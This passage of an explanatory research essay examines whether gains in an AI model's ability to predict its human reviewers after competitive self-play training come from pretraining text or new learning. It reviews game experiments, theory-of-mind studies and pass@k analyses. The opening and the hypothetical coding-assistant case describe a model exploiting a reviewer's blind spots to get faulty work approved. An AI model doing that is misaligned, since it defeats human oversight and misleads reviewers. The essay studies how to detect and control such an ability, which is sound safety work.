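# Telling Human Models Inherited from Text Apart from Opponent Modeling Learned in Competitive Reinforcement Learning

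## The question and the background it needs

Opponent modeling is the prediction of another player's next move from that player's behavior so far. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, may learn it when developers train them to win games against other players. They have already learned a great deal about how people think and act, because their training begins with a vast amount of text, much of it written by people. If a language model is better at predicting its human supervisors after competitive training, the improvement could have at least two sources. The model may have learned a new ability from the competition, or it may have started making better use of what it had learned from text.

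An overseer is a person who evaluates, approves or corrects what a model does, such as a rater who scores chat replies or an engineer who signs off on code changes. Developers might welcome an assistant that gets better at anticipating its overseer's objections, because it needs fewer rounds of correction. But a model that can predict which faults a reviewer will overlook could also get faulty work approved.

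### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, an automatic procedure runs the network on a huge collection of documents and adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which only continues documents. A well-chosen prompt can still make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how earlier researchers did this by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

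Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, continues the same next-token training on a much smaller, curated set of requests paired with good responses. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage elicits and formats existing abilities more than it adds new ones.

Reinforcement learning trains the network on its own attempts instead of example answers. A scoring process gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The reward can reflect people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In the older form of this training, an episode ends after a single reply. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts that with training over many turns,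 where each action changes what the model sees next. Most games need the many-turn form.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add to a model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, calls it "a sculptor, not a source" because training cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. This is true of any single update, but the argument is weaker over thousands of updates, because each one changes which attempts the model makes next.

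Actual training runs are more complicated than this outline. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents one in unusual detail. The team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. A "mid-training" stage added about 1.9 trillion more, including transcripts of AI agents at work. The team then used reinforcement learning in five domains, with environments that included simulated users, followed by a last round of fine-tuning on demonstrations. Roughly 10 trillion of the project's pretraining tokens were synthetic (generated by AI pipelines), and one of its pretraining datasets covers reasoning, planning and games.

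"Learned from human text" is shorthand, because a current base model may also have learned from machine-written dialogue and game play before competitive training. The starting checkpoint is the exact version of the model from which competitive training begins, and it has usually already gone through instruction tuning.

### Why predicting text rewards predicting people

Text records what people said, wanted and decided, so information about the people in a text and the person who wrote it helps a program predict it. Marks and colleagues had a base model complete a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing the same job for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation depends on what Linda believes, what David wants, and Linda's ignorance of what he wants. Psychologists use the term "theory of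 mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, including beliefs one does not share, and to use them to predict behavior.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tests the argument on a small case. Andreas generated 10,000 documents for an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes the statements in a set A, another believes those in a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each document contains ten statements from a single unnamed author. To predict well, a small network trained on these documents has to infer the author's type, since the type determines which statements can follow.

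Andreas tested whether the network had done so by using a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read specific information from a network's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). The probe recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy from the activations partway through a document. The test articles were not used in training, so memorization could not explain this result. The information also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

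Real authors are more complex than lists of statements, and Andreas claims only that real language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of beliefs, desires and intentions. But the incentive is the same. When one programmer reviews another's code in an online thread, a network can predict the text more easily if it tracks what the reviewer objects to. The human model is whatever within the system lets it predict how people in general, or a kind of person, will judge or act.

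### Learning by playing: SPIRAL

In competitive reinforcement learning, a model's reward depends on how well it does against other players. In self-play the other player is a copy of the model itself, so the opponent improves as the model does. The Go program AlphaGo trained partly in this way. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models with three text games. In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board. Kuhn poker uses a three-card deck; each player holds one card, the third stays face down, and the players bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which are worth different amounts to each of them, so it helps to work out what the other player values.

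The reward comes only at the end of a game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A single network plays both seats, with an instruction that identifies its current seat. Some seats are better than others, so Liu and colleagues keep a running average *b* of the results for each game and seat, and weight the update by *A* = *R* − *b*, where *R* is the result of the game. Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe has lately averaged 0.4 (an invented figure). A win from that seat then counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4.

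Liu and colleagues tested what this correction contributed with an ablation, which means repeating the training with one component removed. Without the correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

The full method raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which resemble the games. When the model trained on poker alone, self-play brought the average to 43.4%, while training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, left it at 33.4%. Fixed-opponent training did raise the win rate against Gemini from zero to 62.5%, so the model had apparently learned to beat that opponent but had learned little that carried over.

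Other results in the same paper make it harder to credit competition with the whole gain. Reinforcement learning on math problems, with no opponent at all, took the same base model to 46.0%. Six of the eight tests are mathematical, so that comparison favors the math training, and adding SPIRAL afterward still raised the average to 47.9%. The win rates against a stronger Gemini model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, are more telling:

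| Win rate (%) | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Simple Negotiation | Truth and Deception | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5 | 21.5 | 15.6 | 49.6 | 18.7 |
| Instruction-tuned model, no SPIRAL training | 52.7 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 75.5 | 57.6 |
| Base model after SPIRAL on three games | 54.3 | 53.9 | 33.2 | 84.0 | 59.5 |

The instruction-tuned model came within two points of the SPIRAL model on average and clearly beat it at negotiation. The base model did worse at tic-tac-toe than a player choosing moves at random, who won 24.5% of the time. That suggests many of the base model's losses came from trouble producing sensible moves and had little to do with misjudging the opponent. The one result that points the other way is the SPIRAL model's 8.5-point lead in Truth and Deception, a game it had never trained on. In that game, one player knows which statement is true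 and tries to mislead the other in conversation, which makes it the closest thing in the paper to a test of theory of mind.

Liu and colleagues showed that self-play on simple games can improve a model's performance well outside those games. They tested their models on benchmarks and against other AI systems but never on predicting people, so their results don't show whether self-play also improves how well a model predicts human judgment.

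Later systems used different games. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added the cooperative card game Hanabi to develop theory of mind. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write 26 new games. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used group games with hidden roles and open conversation. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also added training objectives for reading other players and for influencing them.

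### Where did the nine points come from?

In a hypothetical case, a company's coding assistant submits its changes to a human reviewer, who approves each one or sends it back. Given a new change and some of the reviewer's earlier comments, the assistant predicts the verdict correctly 62% of the time. Its developers then train it by self-play on negotiation games that contain no code and no reviewers, and its accuracy on fresh changes rises to 71%. The question is what produced the nine-point gain.

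Players do better in negotiation games when they can work out what the other side will settle for from the offers it accepts and refuses. The model may have learned to do this in the games and may now do it with the reviewer, treating each rejected change as a refused offer. If so, it has learned an opponent model, which predicts what a particular player will do from that player's behavior so far.

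But the base model had probably also been trained on many public code reviews, including the arguments in them. It may have been able to reach 71% all along but rarely used what it had learned until the games rewarded it for taking the other party into account. Or training on the games may have combined older skills into a procedure the model could not carry out before.

SPIRAL's benchmark results also suggest a more ordinary explanation. Self-play may have improved the model's step-by-step reasoning so that it now spots more bugs, and a bug makes rejection more likely whoever the reviewer is. A score of 71% is consistent with all of these explanations.

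The two possible origins of the ability call for different precautions. If competition creates it, the choice of training environment controls it. A company that did not want a model skilled at anticipating its reviewers could leave out the negotiation games or change who the model plays against. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the related point that training populations determine which opponents an agent learns to handle. If the ability does come from competition, testing for it before the competitive stage would find little, so the company would need to test during and after that stage.

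If the model inherited the ability from text, leaving the games out of training achieves much less, because other training that rewards using the ability could also bring it out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards replies that people prefer, so it directly rewards any skill at predicting those preferences. The simulated users in *K2-Horizon* might have a similar effect. The company would have to look for unused ability in the base model and the starting checkpoint, and aim its safeguards at how the model uses the ability or at the text that supplied it.

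The nine points may also have a mixed origin. Suppose four came from something the model learned in the games, and five from older knowledge that the games brought out. Dropping the games would then remove the four for good, but the five could return with the next round of training on human approval.

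## What it takes to model an opponent

The coding assistant's prediction accuracy rose from 62% to 71%. Studies of competitive training more often report wins or points, which a player can earn without predicting what other players will do.

### Expectations about people and readings of one person

A human model can predict what a person will do before the system has observed that person. Given a code change and told that a senior engineer will review it, the system can use its human model to assign a probability to what the engineer will do next. An opponent model has no basis for predicting the other player's actions until that player has acted. An overseer model is whatever lets the system predict how a particular overseer will judge its work. It usually contains a human model and something like an opponent model, because the system starts with expectations about reviewers and adjusts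 them based on this reviewer's earlier comments.

A reviewer's verdict also depends on whether the code works, so better bug-finding alone could explain the assistant's gain. A model of the reviewer matters only when the verdict doesn't match the quality of the code, for example because this reviewer habitually overlooks a certain kind of fault.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) separated general expectations from knowledge of an individual agent, using a system simple enough to check. Their ToMnet is a neural network that observes simulated agents moving around a small grid and predicts what they will do. They call the expectations stored in its trained weights a general theory of mind, and the summary it forms while observing one new agent an agent-specific theory of mind. Statisticians would call these a prior and a posterior, meaning what an observer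 expects before and after seeing evidence.

In the first experiment, each agent chose among five moves (up, down, left, right, stay) with fixed probabilities. Agents in one population had a strong favorite move, while agents in another spread their choices more evenly. Before an observer sees a new agent move, the probability that it will step left is 0.2 in either population. After the agent steps left once, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (1 + *α*)/(1 + 5*α*) that it will do so again, where *α* describes how evenly the population spreads its choices. This probability is 0.96 with *α* = 0.01 (strong favorites) and 0.25 with *α* = 3. ToMnets trained on a single population came close to this ideal calculation.

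So an observer with the right expectations about the population learns more from the same evidence about an individual. This complicates a natural test for the coding assistant, which is to hide the reviewer's earlier comments and see whether its gain persists. If it does, an opponent model cannot be responsible. But if the gain appears only when the assistant sees the comments, it may have learned to read individuals from the games, or it may be making better use of what it learned about reviewers from text.

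ToMnet also learned that agents can act on false beliefs. Some of the agents it observed could see only the squares around them, and objects occasionally swapped places out of their view. ToMnet learned to predict the behavior of agents that had missed a swap. It learned this only by watching, without competing against an opponent or training on human text, so competition is not the only possible source of an opponent model.

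### Winning without a model

A version of hide-and-seek with two hiding places makes the hard cases easy to work through. The seeker and the hider each choose hiding place 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The winner gains 1 point and the loser loses 1, so the game is zero-sum.

A minimax strategy gives a player the best result it can guarantee against any opponent. Here it means choosing 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. If the opponent chooses 1 with probability *q*, the seeker's expected payoff is 2*q* − 1 from choosing 1 and 1 − 2*q* from choosing 0. A coin flip averages these to zero whatever *q* is, so the seeker needs no information about the opponent. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) note in *The Social Bayesian Brain* that such a policy stops the other player from controlling one's earnings.

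SPIRAL's training games include tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, which are both two-player zero-sum games. A model can get better at both by moving closer to minimax play, which limits its expected losses against any opponent without requiring it to model that opponent. Higher win rates after self-play on such games are therefore weak evidence of opponent modeling.

Some opponents are so regular that a player can beat them without predicting their moves. A win-stay/lose-shift player repeats a choice that won and switches after a loss. Suppose a seeker faces a hider with this habit. If their choices matched, the hider lost and will switch, so the seeker should switch too. If their choices differed, the hider won and will stay at the place the seeker did not pick, so the seeker should again switch. A seeker who alternates between 0 and 1 therefore wins every round from the second onward without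 looking at the hider's moves. Alternating works equally well for a hider against a win-stay/lose-shift seeker.

Similarly, an assistant could learn to attach tests to every change. A reviewer who likes tests would then approve more of its work, even though the assistant has predicted nothing about that reviewer.

A player who notices an opponent's habit over twenty rounds and predicts the next move has an opponent model, even if the player never represents what the opponent believes. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) defend this definition in *Position*. They point out that a system can predict another agent perfectly from a variable that only correlates with what the agent is considering, and that the definition of an ability should not depend on how a system achieves it. Whether a network represents beliefs is a separate question that requires other evidence, such as probes of its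 activations.

### From a history to a payoff

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, break a round of such a game into a chain:

history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

The history contains both players' past choices and the payoffs. The forecast *f* is the player's estimate of *q*, the probability that the opponent will choose 1. The best response is the choice that would earn the most if the forecast were right. A seeker should match the opponent's more likely choice, and a hider should avoid it. The action is the choice the player actually makes, and its payoff also depends on the opponent's choice. The finished round then joins the history, and an adaptive opponent learns from it too.

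Here is an invented history from the seeker's side:

| Round | Seeker | Opponent | Seeker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The opponent has chosen 1 in four of five rounds. A simple forecasting rule adds one imaginary observation of each choice, to avoid extreme forecasts from little evidence, and estimates the probability that the opponent chooses 1 next as *f* = (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) ≈ 0.714. The seeker should therefore choose 1, while a hider with the same forecast should choose 0.

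The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the forecast probability that the opponent chooses 1 is 0.714, the score is (0.714 − 1)² ≈ 0.082 when the opponent chooses 1 and 0.714² ≈ 0.510 when it chooses 0. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

When the opponent is a program, researchers can also look up *q* and compare the forecast with it. If *q* was 0.6, the forecast's squared error is (0.714 − 0.6)² ≈ 0.013, which is worse than the 0.010 from always answering 0.5. But the forecast was on the correct side of 0.5, so it still led to the best action in either role, with an expected payoff of 0.2 points. A player who relied on the more accurate 0.5 would have had no reason to prefer either action.

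The mean squared error (MSE) averages these squared errors over many rounds. Its advantage over the Brier score is that it excludes the opponent's own randomness. The expected Brier score is (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), so when *q* = 0.6, even a perfect forecast (*f* = *q*) has an expected score of 0.24. For human reviewers, *q* is unknown, so a study of people has to score forecasts against outcomes and compare each forecaster with simple baselines on the same decisions.

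A player's payoff could rise for several reasons. Its forecasts may have improved, or it may have started acting on forecasts it was already making. It may also have become harder to predict, which would lower an adaptive opponent's score even if the player's own forecasts were no better. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) similarly object to win rates because a win rate mixes pattern recognition, planning, opponent modeling and luck. They have a language model forecast a game of rock-paper-scissors that it watches but doesn't play. This isolates prediction but doesn't show whether the model would use its predictions in play.

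### Good forecasts, bad moves

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that always made the same move. They measured how accurately each model predicted the program's moves and its regret, which is how much less it earned than the best possible play would have. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the program's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. Its regret was 0.971 points per round, about what random play would give. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048.

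By contrast, a newer reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had a regret of only 0.074 against the same kind of program, although it correctly predicted just 63.7% of the moves. It played better than a player acting on its stated predictions would have. Asking a model for a forecast therefore does not reliably reveal what its play depends on.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a gap between estimate and action in three more recent open models. They used probes to read each model's estimate of its opponent's strategy from its activations during simple two-action games. A best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of the games. Part of the loss had nothing to do with opponents, because the models favored whichever action was labeled "A" and often passed over the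 better action when it was labeled "B". Training that only removed this habit would raise payoffs. In GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the gap mostly disappeared in two-action games but returned in three-action games.

A model's default preference can also produce good play by accident. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines repeated games in which players cooperate or defect. In most of these games, a model that identified its opponent correctly was more likely to choose the best action. Correct identification mattered less when defecting was the best action, because the model already leaned toward defecting when unsure.

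These failures matter for working out where the assistant's ability came from. If a model already forecasts people's moves well but ignores those forecasts when it acts, competitive training could raise its payoffs a great deal just by teaching it to use them. The model would become more effective against people without having learned anything new about them.

### Opponents that form beliefs

To check each link separately, researchers need opponents whose beliefs they know. Devaine and colleagues supplied a family of such opponents called *k*-ToM (ToM for theory of mind), where *k* is the number of levels of "I think that you think". A 0-ToM player assumes that its opponent chooses 1 with a probability that drifts over time, and updates its estimate of that probability after every move. A 1-ToM player assumes that it faces a 0-ToM player and works out what that player now expects. If a 1-ToM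 hider has often chosen 1 recently, it infers that the seeker expects another 1, so it chooses 0. A 2-ToM player assumes that its opponent is either 0-ToM or 1-ToM, and learns from the opponent's moves which is more likely.

In a companion paper, *Theory of Mind* (2014), Devaine and colleagues explain that competition calls for this kind of recursion because a rival's actions depend on what the rival believes about you.

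*The Social Bayesian Brain* tested these players against 26 people in games of 60 rounds. Participants believed they were playing hide-and-seek against each other in one condition and choosing between two slot machines in the other. In both, they actually faced the same programs: 0-ToM, 1-ToM, 2-ToM and one that chose randomly with a bias. On average, participants won 1.8 more rounds than they lost in the hide-and-seek version and lost 1.3 more than they won in the slot-machine version. They always played the slot-machine version second, so fatigue may have contributed to the difference, but their scores against the biased program did not differ between the two versions.

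The description of the task apparently changed how well the same people handled an opponent, with no extra training. If that can happen in people, a better score after a language model's training doesn't prove that the model has gained a new ability.

Beating a *k*-ToM player does not prove that someone is reasoning about its beliefs. Devaine and colleagues found that a weighted sum of both players' past moves could reproduce 72% to 86% of these programs' choices. They accept that a player could in principle learn the right replies from such patterns, although their participants showed hardly any sign of this within a session.

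### The hide-and-seek experiment

Xie and colleagues used these programs to test language models. Each main condition had 20 matches of 50 rounds in a given role. The opponents were 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM players, a win-stay/lose-shift player, a player that chose randomly with a bias, and one that learned the value of each action from its rewards. The models were given the rules, their role and the history, but not the type of opponent they faced.

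Xie and colleagues measured payoff in the live matches. They tested forecasts on recorded matches, so that every model received the same history and no answer could change what came next. In a third set of tests, they gave the models information that players normally lack, such as the opponent's type or its current belief about what the model would do.

Bigger models did not play better against the 2-ToM opponent. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, averaged −4.9 points per match as seeker and −11.1 as hider. The 72-billion version did worse, at −13.0 and −16.1. But against the win-stay/lose-shift player, an untrained 72-billion model scored exactly 48 in each of 20 matches, which is the score of a player who loses the first round and then alternates.

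Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on recorded games, where the correct answer was the best reply to the opponent's actual move. This was supervised training on actions, with no reward for winning and no target for forecasts. Against the 2-ToM player, the model's average payoff as seeker rose by 15.8 points, from −13.5 to +2.3. Its average as hider rose by 13.2 points but stayed slightly negative, at −1.2.

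The seeker's win rate rose from 36.5% to 52.3% of rounds, but most of that gain didn't require reading the opponent better. Choosing by coin flip wins 50% of rounds on average against any opponent, so the seeker could have gained 13.5 of the 15.8 points just by becoming unpredictable.

The untrained model may also have lost points by responding wrongly to its own predictions. In a related test, the model wrote down a prediction of the opponent's move and then its own best action. As hider, it named the action that fitted its prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions. As seeker, it did so in only 394. In both roles it tended to name the opposite of the predicted move, which is correct for a hider but wrong for a seeker. Correcting that mistake would raise a seeker's payoff even if its predictions stayed the same.

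The forecast tests used another version of the 7-billion model, which Xie and colleagues had trained to write out its prediction and best action before moving. Its payoffs against the 2-ToM player had also risen in both roles. On six recorded histories, its forecasts had an MSE of 0.131, better than the untrained model's 0.168 but worse than the 0.052 from always answering 0.5. Its reports of what the opponent believed were also less accurate than the constant answer, with an MSE of 0.016 against 0.011. The sample is small and the answer format differed from live play, but the results provide no evidence that accurate forecasts explain the higher payoffs. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a board game with hidden information, where a model's stated beliefs scored worse than a uniform guess.

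Training directly on the opponent's probabilities improved forecasts. With a description of the opponent's type and settings in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's MSE fell from 0.081 to 0.010 on 60 new matches, well below the constant answer's 0.059. But when Xie and colleagues removed the description on a fresh set of matches, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. The model had learned to predict an opponent described to it, but was much worse at inferring from the moves which opponent it faced. When half the training examples omitted the description, the error on matches without one fell by about a third, from 0.049 to 0.034, although forecasts of the 0-ToM player got worse.

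GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from OpenAI, also did well only when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's exact rules. With them, its forecasts came within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 decisions. Without them, its reports of the opponent's beliefs had a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 for the constant answer. The histories did contain usable information. A separate predictor trained on other matches forecast the opponent's moves from the same observations with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4.

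Xie and colleagues then replaced GPT-5.4's estimate of the opponent's belief with the true one. Across the same 54 decisions, its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best action 52 times instead of 36. Beliefs taken from other matches led to clearly worse choices than the true ones, so the improvement depended on what the belief was, not just on having one in the prompt. GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief well but had trouble inferring one from play, whereas Llama-2 had trouble acting on forecasts that were already accurate. The same rise in payoff could therefore reflect better inference in GPT-5.4 and better use of forecasts in Llama-2.

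The study also includes reinforcement learning, on the 7-billion model. The largest run rewarded it for predicting the opponent's recorded move correctly and for choosing the right reply. These are its average payoffs per match at three points in training:

| Opponent | Role | 100 updates | 300 updates | 600 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay/lose-shift | Seeker | +29.6 | +34.8 | +38.3 |
| Win-stay/lose-shift | Hider | +25.1 | +30.0 | +33.4 |
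| 2-ToM | Seeker | −1.8 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| 2-ToM | Hider | −2.8 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Seeker | −14.1 | −10.2 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Hider | −7.3 | −10.1 | −17.5 |

The model's high scores came against the opponent that a player can beat by alternating. Against the 2-ToM player it scored close to what coin flipping would earn, and against GPT-5.4 it lost in both roles. Xie and colleagues have no matching test of the model before this run, so the table cannot show how much the reinforcement learning added. The training also used stored games and did not reward the model for winning live ones, so it was not the kind of self-play SPIRAL used.

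A much smaller run does have scores from before and after its 25 updates, which rewarded accurate probabilities and good choices. The seeker's average payoff rose from −13.7 to −4.3, while its accuracy at predicting the opponent's next move fell from 70% to 60%. With only six matches in each role, either change could be partly due to chance.

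## Elicited, recombined or newly learned

Suppose the coding assistant got better at predicting its reviewer after the negotiation games, and not only at finding bugs. The improvement is elicitation if training made the model more reliably use an ability it already had. It is composition if training joined existing abilities into a procedure the model could not carry out before, and acquisition if training gave the model an ability whose components it lacked.

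The assistant's gain would be elicitation if it could already predict this reviewer's verdicts well but usually judged the code alone. It would be composition if the assistant could already infer a reviewer's standards from past comments and apply a stated standard to a new change, but had never combined the two. It would be acquisition if the assistant could not infer anyone's standards from their behavior until it learned to in the games.

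Competitive reinforcement learning can combine skills a model learned from text into an ability it didn't have before, a case that a choice between "new" and "old" leaves out. Such an ability depends on both sources. Removing the relevant text from pretraining would remove one of the skills, and removing the games would remove the training that combined them.

### Counting successes over many attempts

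Most of the evidence on what reinforcement learning adds comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Researchers often measure a model before and after training with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard definition. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then for a single problem

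pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and a benchmark score is the average over all problems. A problem that the model solves in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@128 of about 92%. Researchers don't know *p*, so they draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* attempts that contain no correct one.

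Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in one attempt, while pass@k at a large *k* estimates which problems it can solve at all. Training that only elicits abilities the model already has should therefore raise pass@1 much more than pass@256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 held-out problems. After 450 updates, pass@1 had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, but pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%, so the base model solved more problems than the trained one when given enough attempts. They found similar crossovers in programming and in problems with images. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those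 23 and no others.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model's existing solutions more likely and does not add new ones.

Go programs have learned new strategies from scratch through play, but Yue and colleagues point out that a language model can produce vastly more outputs than a Go program has moves. The model depends on patterns learned in pretraining to produce anything sensible, and outputs that depart from those patterns usually fail and receive no reward. They suggest that training over many turns with an environment might overcome this limit. Competitive games provide that kind of training.

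Later work has found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why*, training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts.

But a model can have a high pass@k even if it very rarely succeeds. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as *k* grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has a nonzero chance of success. An assistant that anticipates its reviewer in one attempt out of 256 has the ability by this standard, though its developers would almost never see it used.

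### Learning f(g(x))

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argued that models have little to learn from reinforcement learning on these benchmarks, because base models can already solve most of the problems with enough attempts. They built a task that pretraining could not have covered, using 25 functions that alter a string of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. One function deletes repeated letters, and another puts a pair of marks around each letter.

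They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to apply each function on its own. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on nested problems such as func_15(func_16(x)), hiding the definitions and rewarding only the correct final string. The test problems nested functions that the model had never seen combined during reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on triples from 5% to about 30%, and on sets of four from 1% to 15%. Training on single functions left both near zero. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs never raised accuracy on triples above 2.6%, so practice with pairs was not enough without reinforcement learning.

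The pass@k results depended on difficulty. On single functions and pairs, the trained model's lead shrank as *k* grew, as in Yue's experiments. On problems with five nested functions, its lead widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Before training, more than half of the failures on triples came from ignoring the nesting altogether. Training on pairs eliminated that error, and most of the remaining mistakes were in applying a single function.

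Yuan and colleagues also tested the models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training on nested strings raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basic Countdown skills. A model without those skills failed completely. If the same holds for predicting people, training on negotiation games could improve an assistant's predictions about code review even though the games contain no code, provided the assistant already knows enough about code review.

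Other experiments show that results depend heavily on the training problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills did well on each skill but mostly failed on problems that required combining two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

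A large gain can also come from choosing better among methods a model already has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forward from the start or backward from the result. Each method suited one type of puzzle, but the model picked between them at random. Through reinforcement learning, it learned to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy on harder puzzles reached at least 95%. Models that knew only one method leveled off at about 60% (forward) and 50% (backward), and never learned the other. By the definitions above, this is mainly elicitation. An assistant might likewise have learned from text how to judge both code and reviewers, and then learn from games when the reviewer matters.

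### Attempts that last several turns

In a game, a player learns about the opponent during the attempt itself. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extended pass@k to cover such tasks. PASS@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each may use up to *T* rounds of interaction. The estimate has the same form as before:

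PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(*n* − *c*_T, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where *c*_T is the number of successes among *n* attempts limited to *T* rounds. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model may have to search for the director's name and then search for that person. If it allows only one search, more attempts won't help.

Zhai and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool, then used 200 questions to train one version by reinforcement learning and another by imitating expert solutions. They tested the starting model and both trained versions on 100 questions that needed two linked searches, with 64 attempts per question of up to five rounds each. The starting model solved 77 questions at least once, the reinforcement-learning version 81 and the imitation version 73. With a single attempt, the starting model did slightly better than the reinforcement-learning version,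 36.3% to 33.5%, so the reinforcement-learning version's advantage appeared only with more attempts.

They read this as an expansion of what the model can do, but the net gain of four questions (five gained, one lost) is weak evidence. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the two models each solved three that the other missed, so differences of this size can arise by chance. Also, a model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time. The contrast with imitation is stronger. The reinforcement-learning version solved nine linked-search questions that the imitation version missed, and missed only one that the imitation version solved.

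Zhai and colleagues' own analysis suggests that training mostly shifted probability toward search strategies the starting model already used. Training may have made some rare successes common enough to show up in 64 attempts. That would count as expansion by their measure, but as elicitation by the definitions used here.

With an opponent or a reviewer, *T* would be the number of exchanges so far. If competition taught a model to work out what a particular individual is like, its lead over the starting checkpoint should grow with *T*.

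### How a rare behavior becomes common

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain mathematically how large changes in behavior can come from elicitation alone. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let *p*₀(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the starting model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, *R* the reward, and *β* the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is

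*q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

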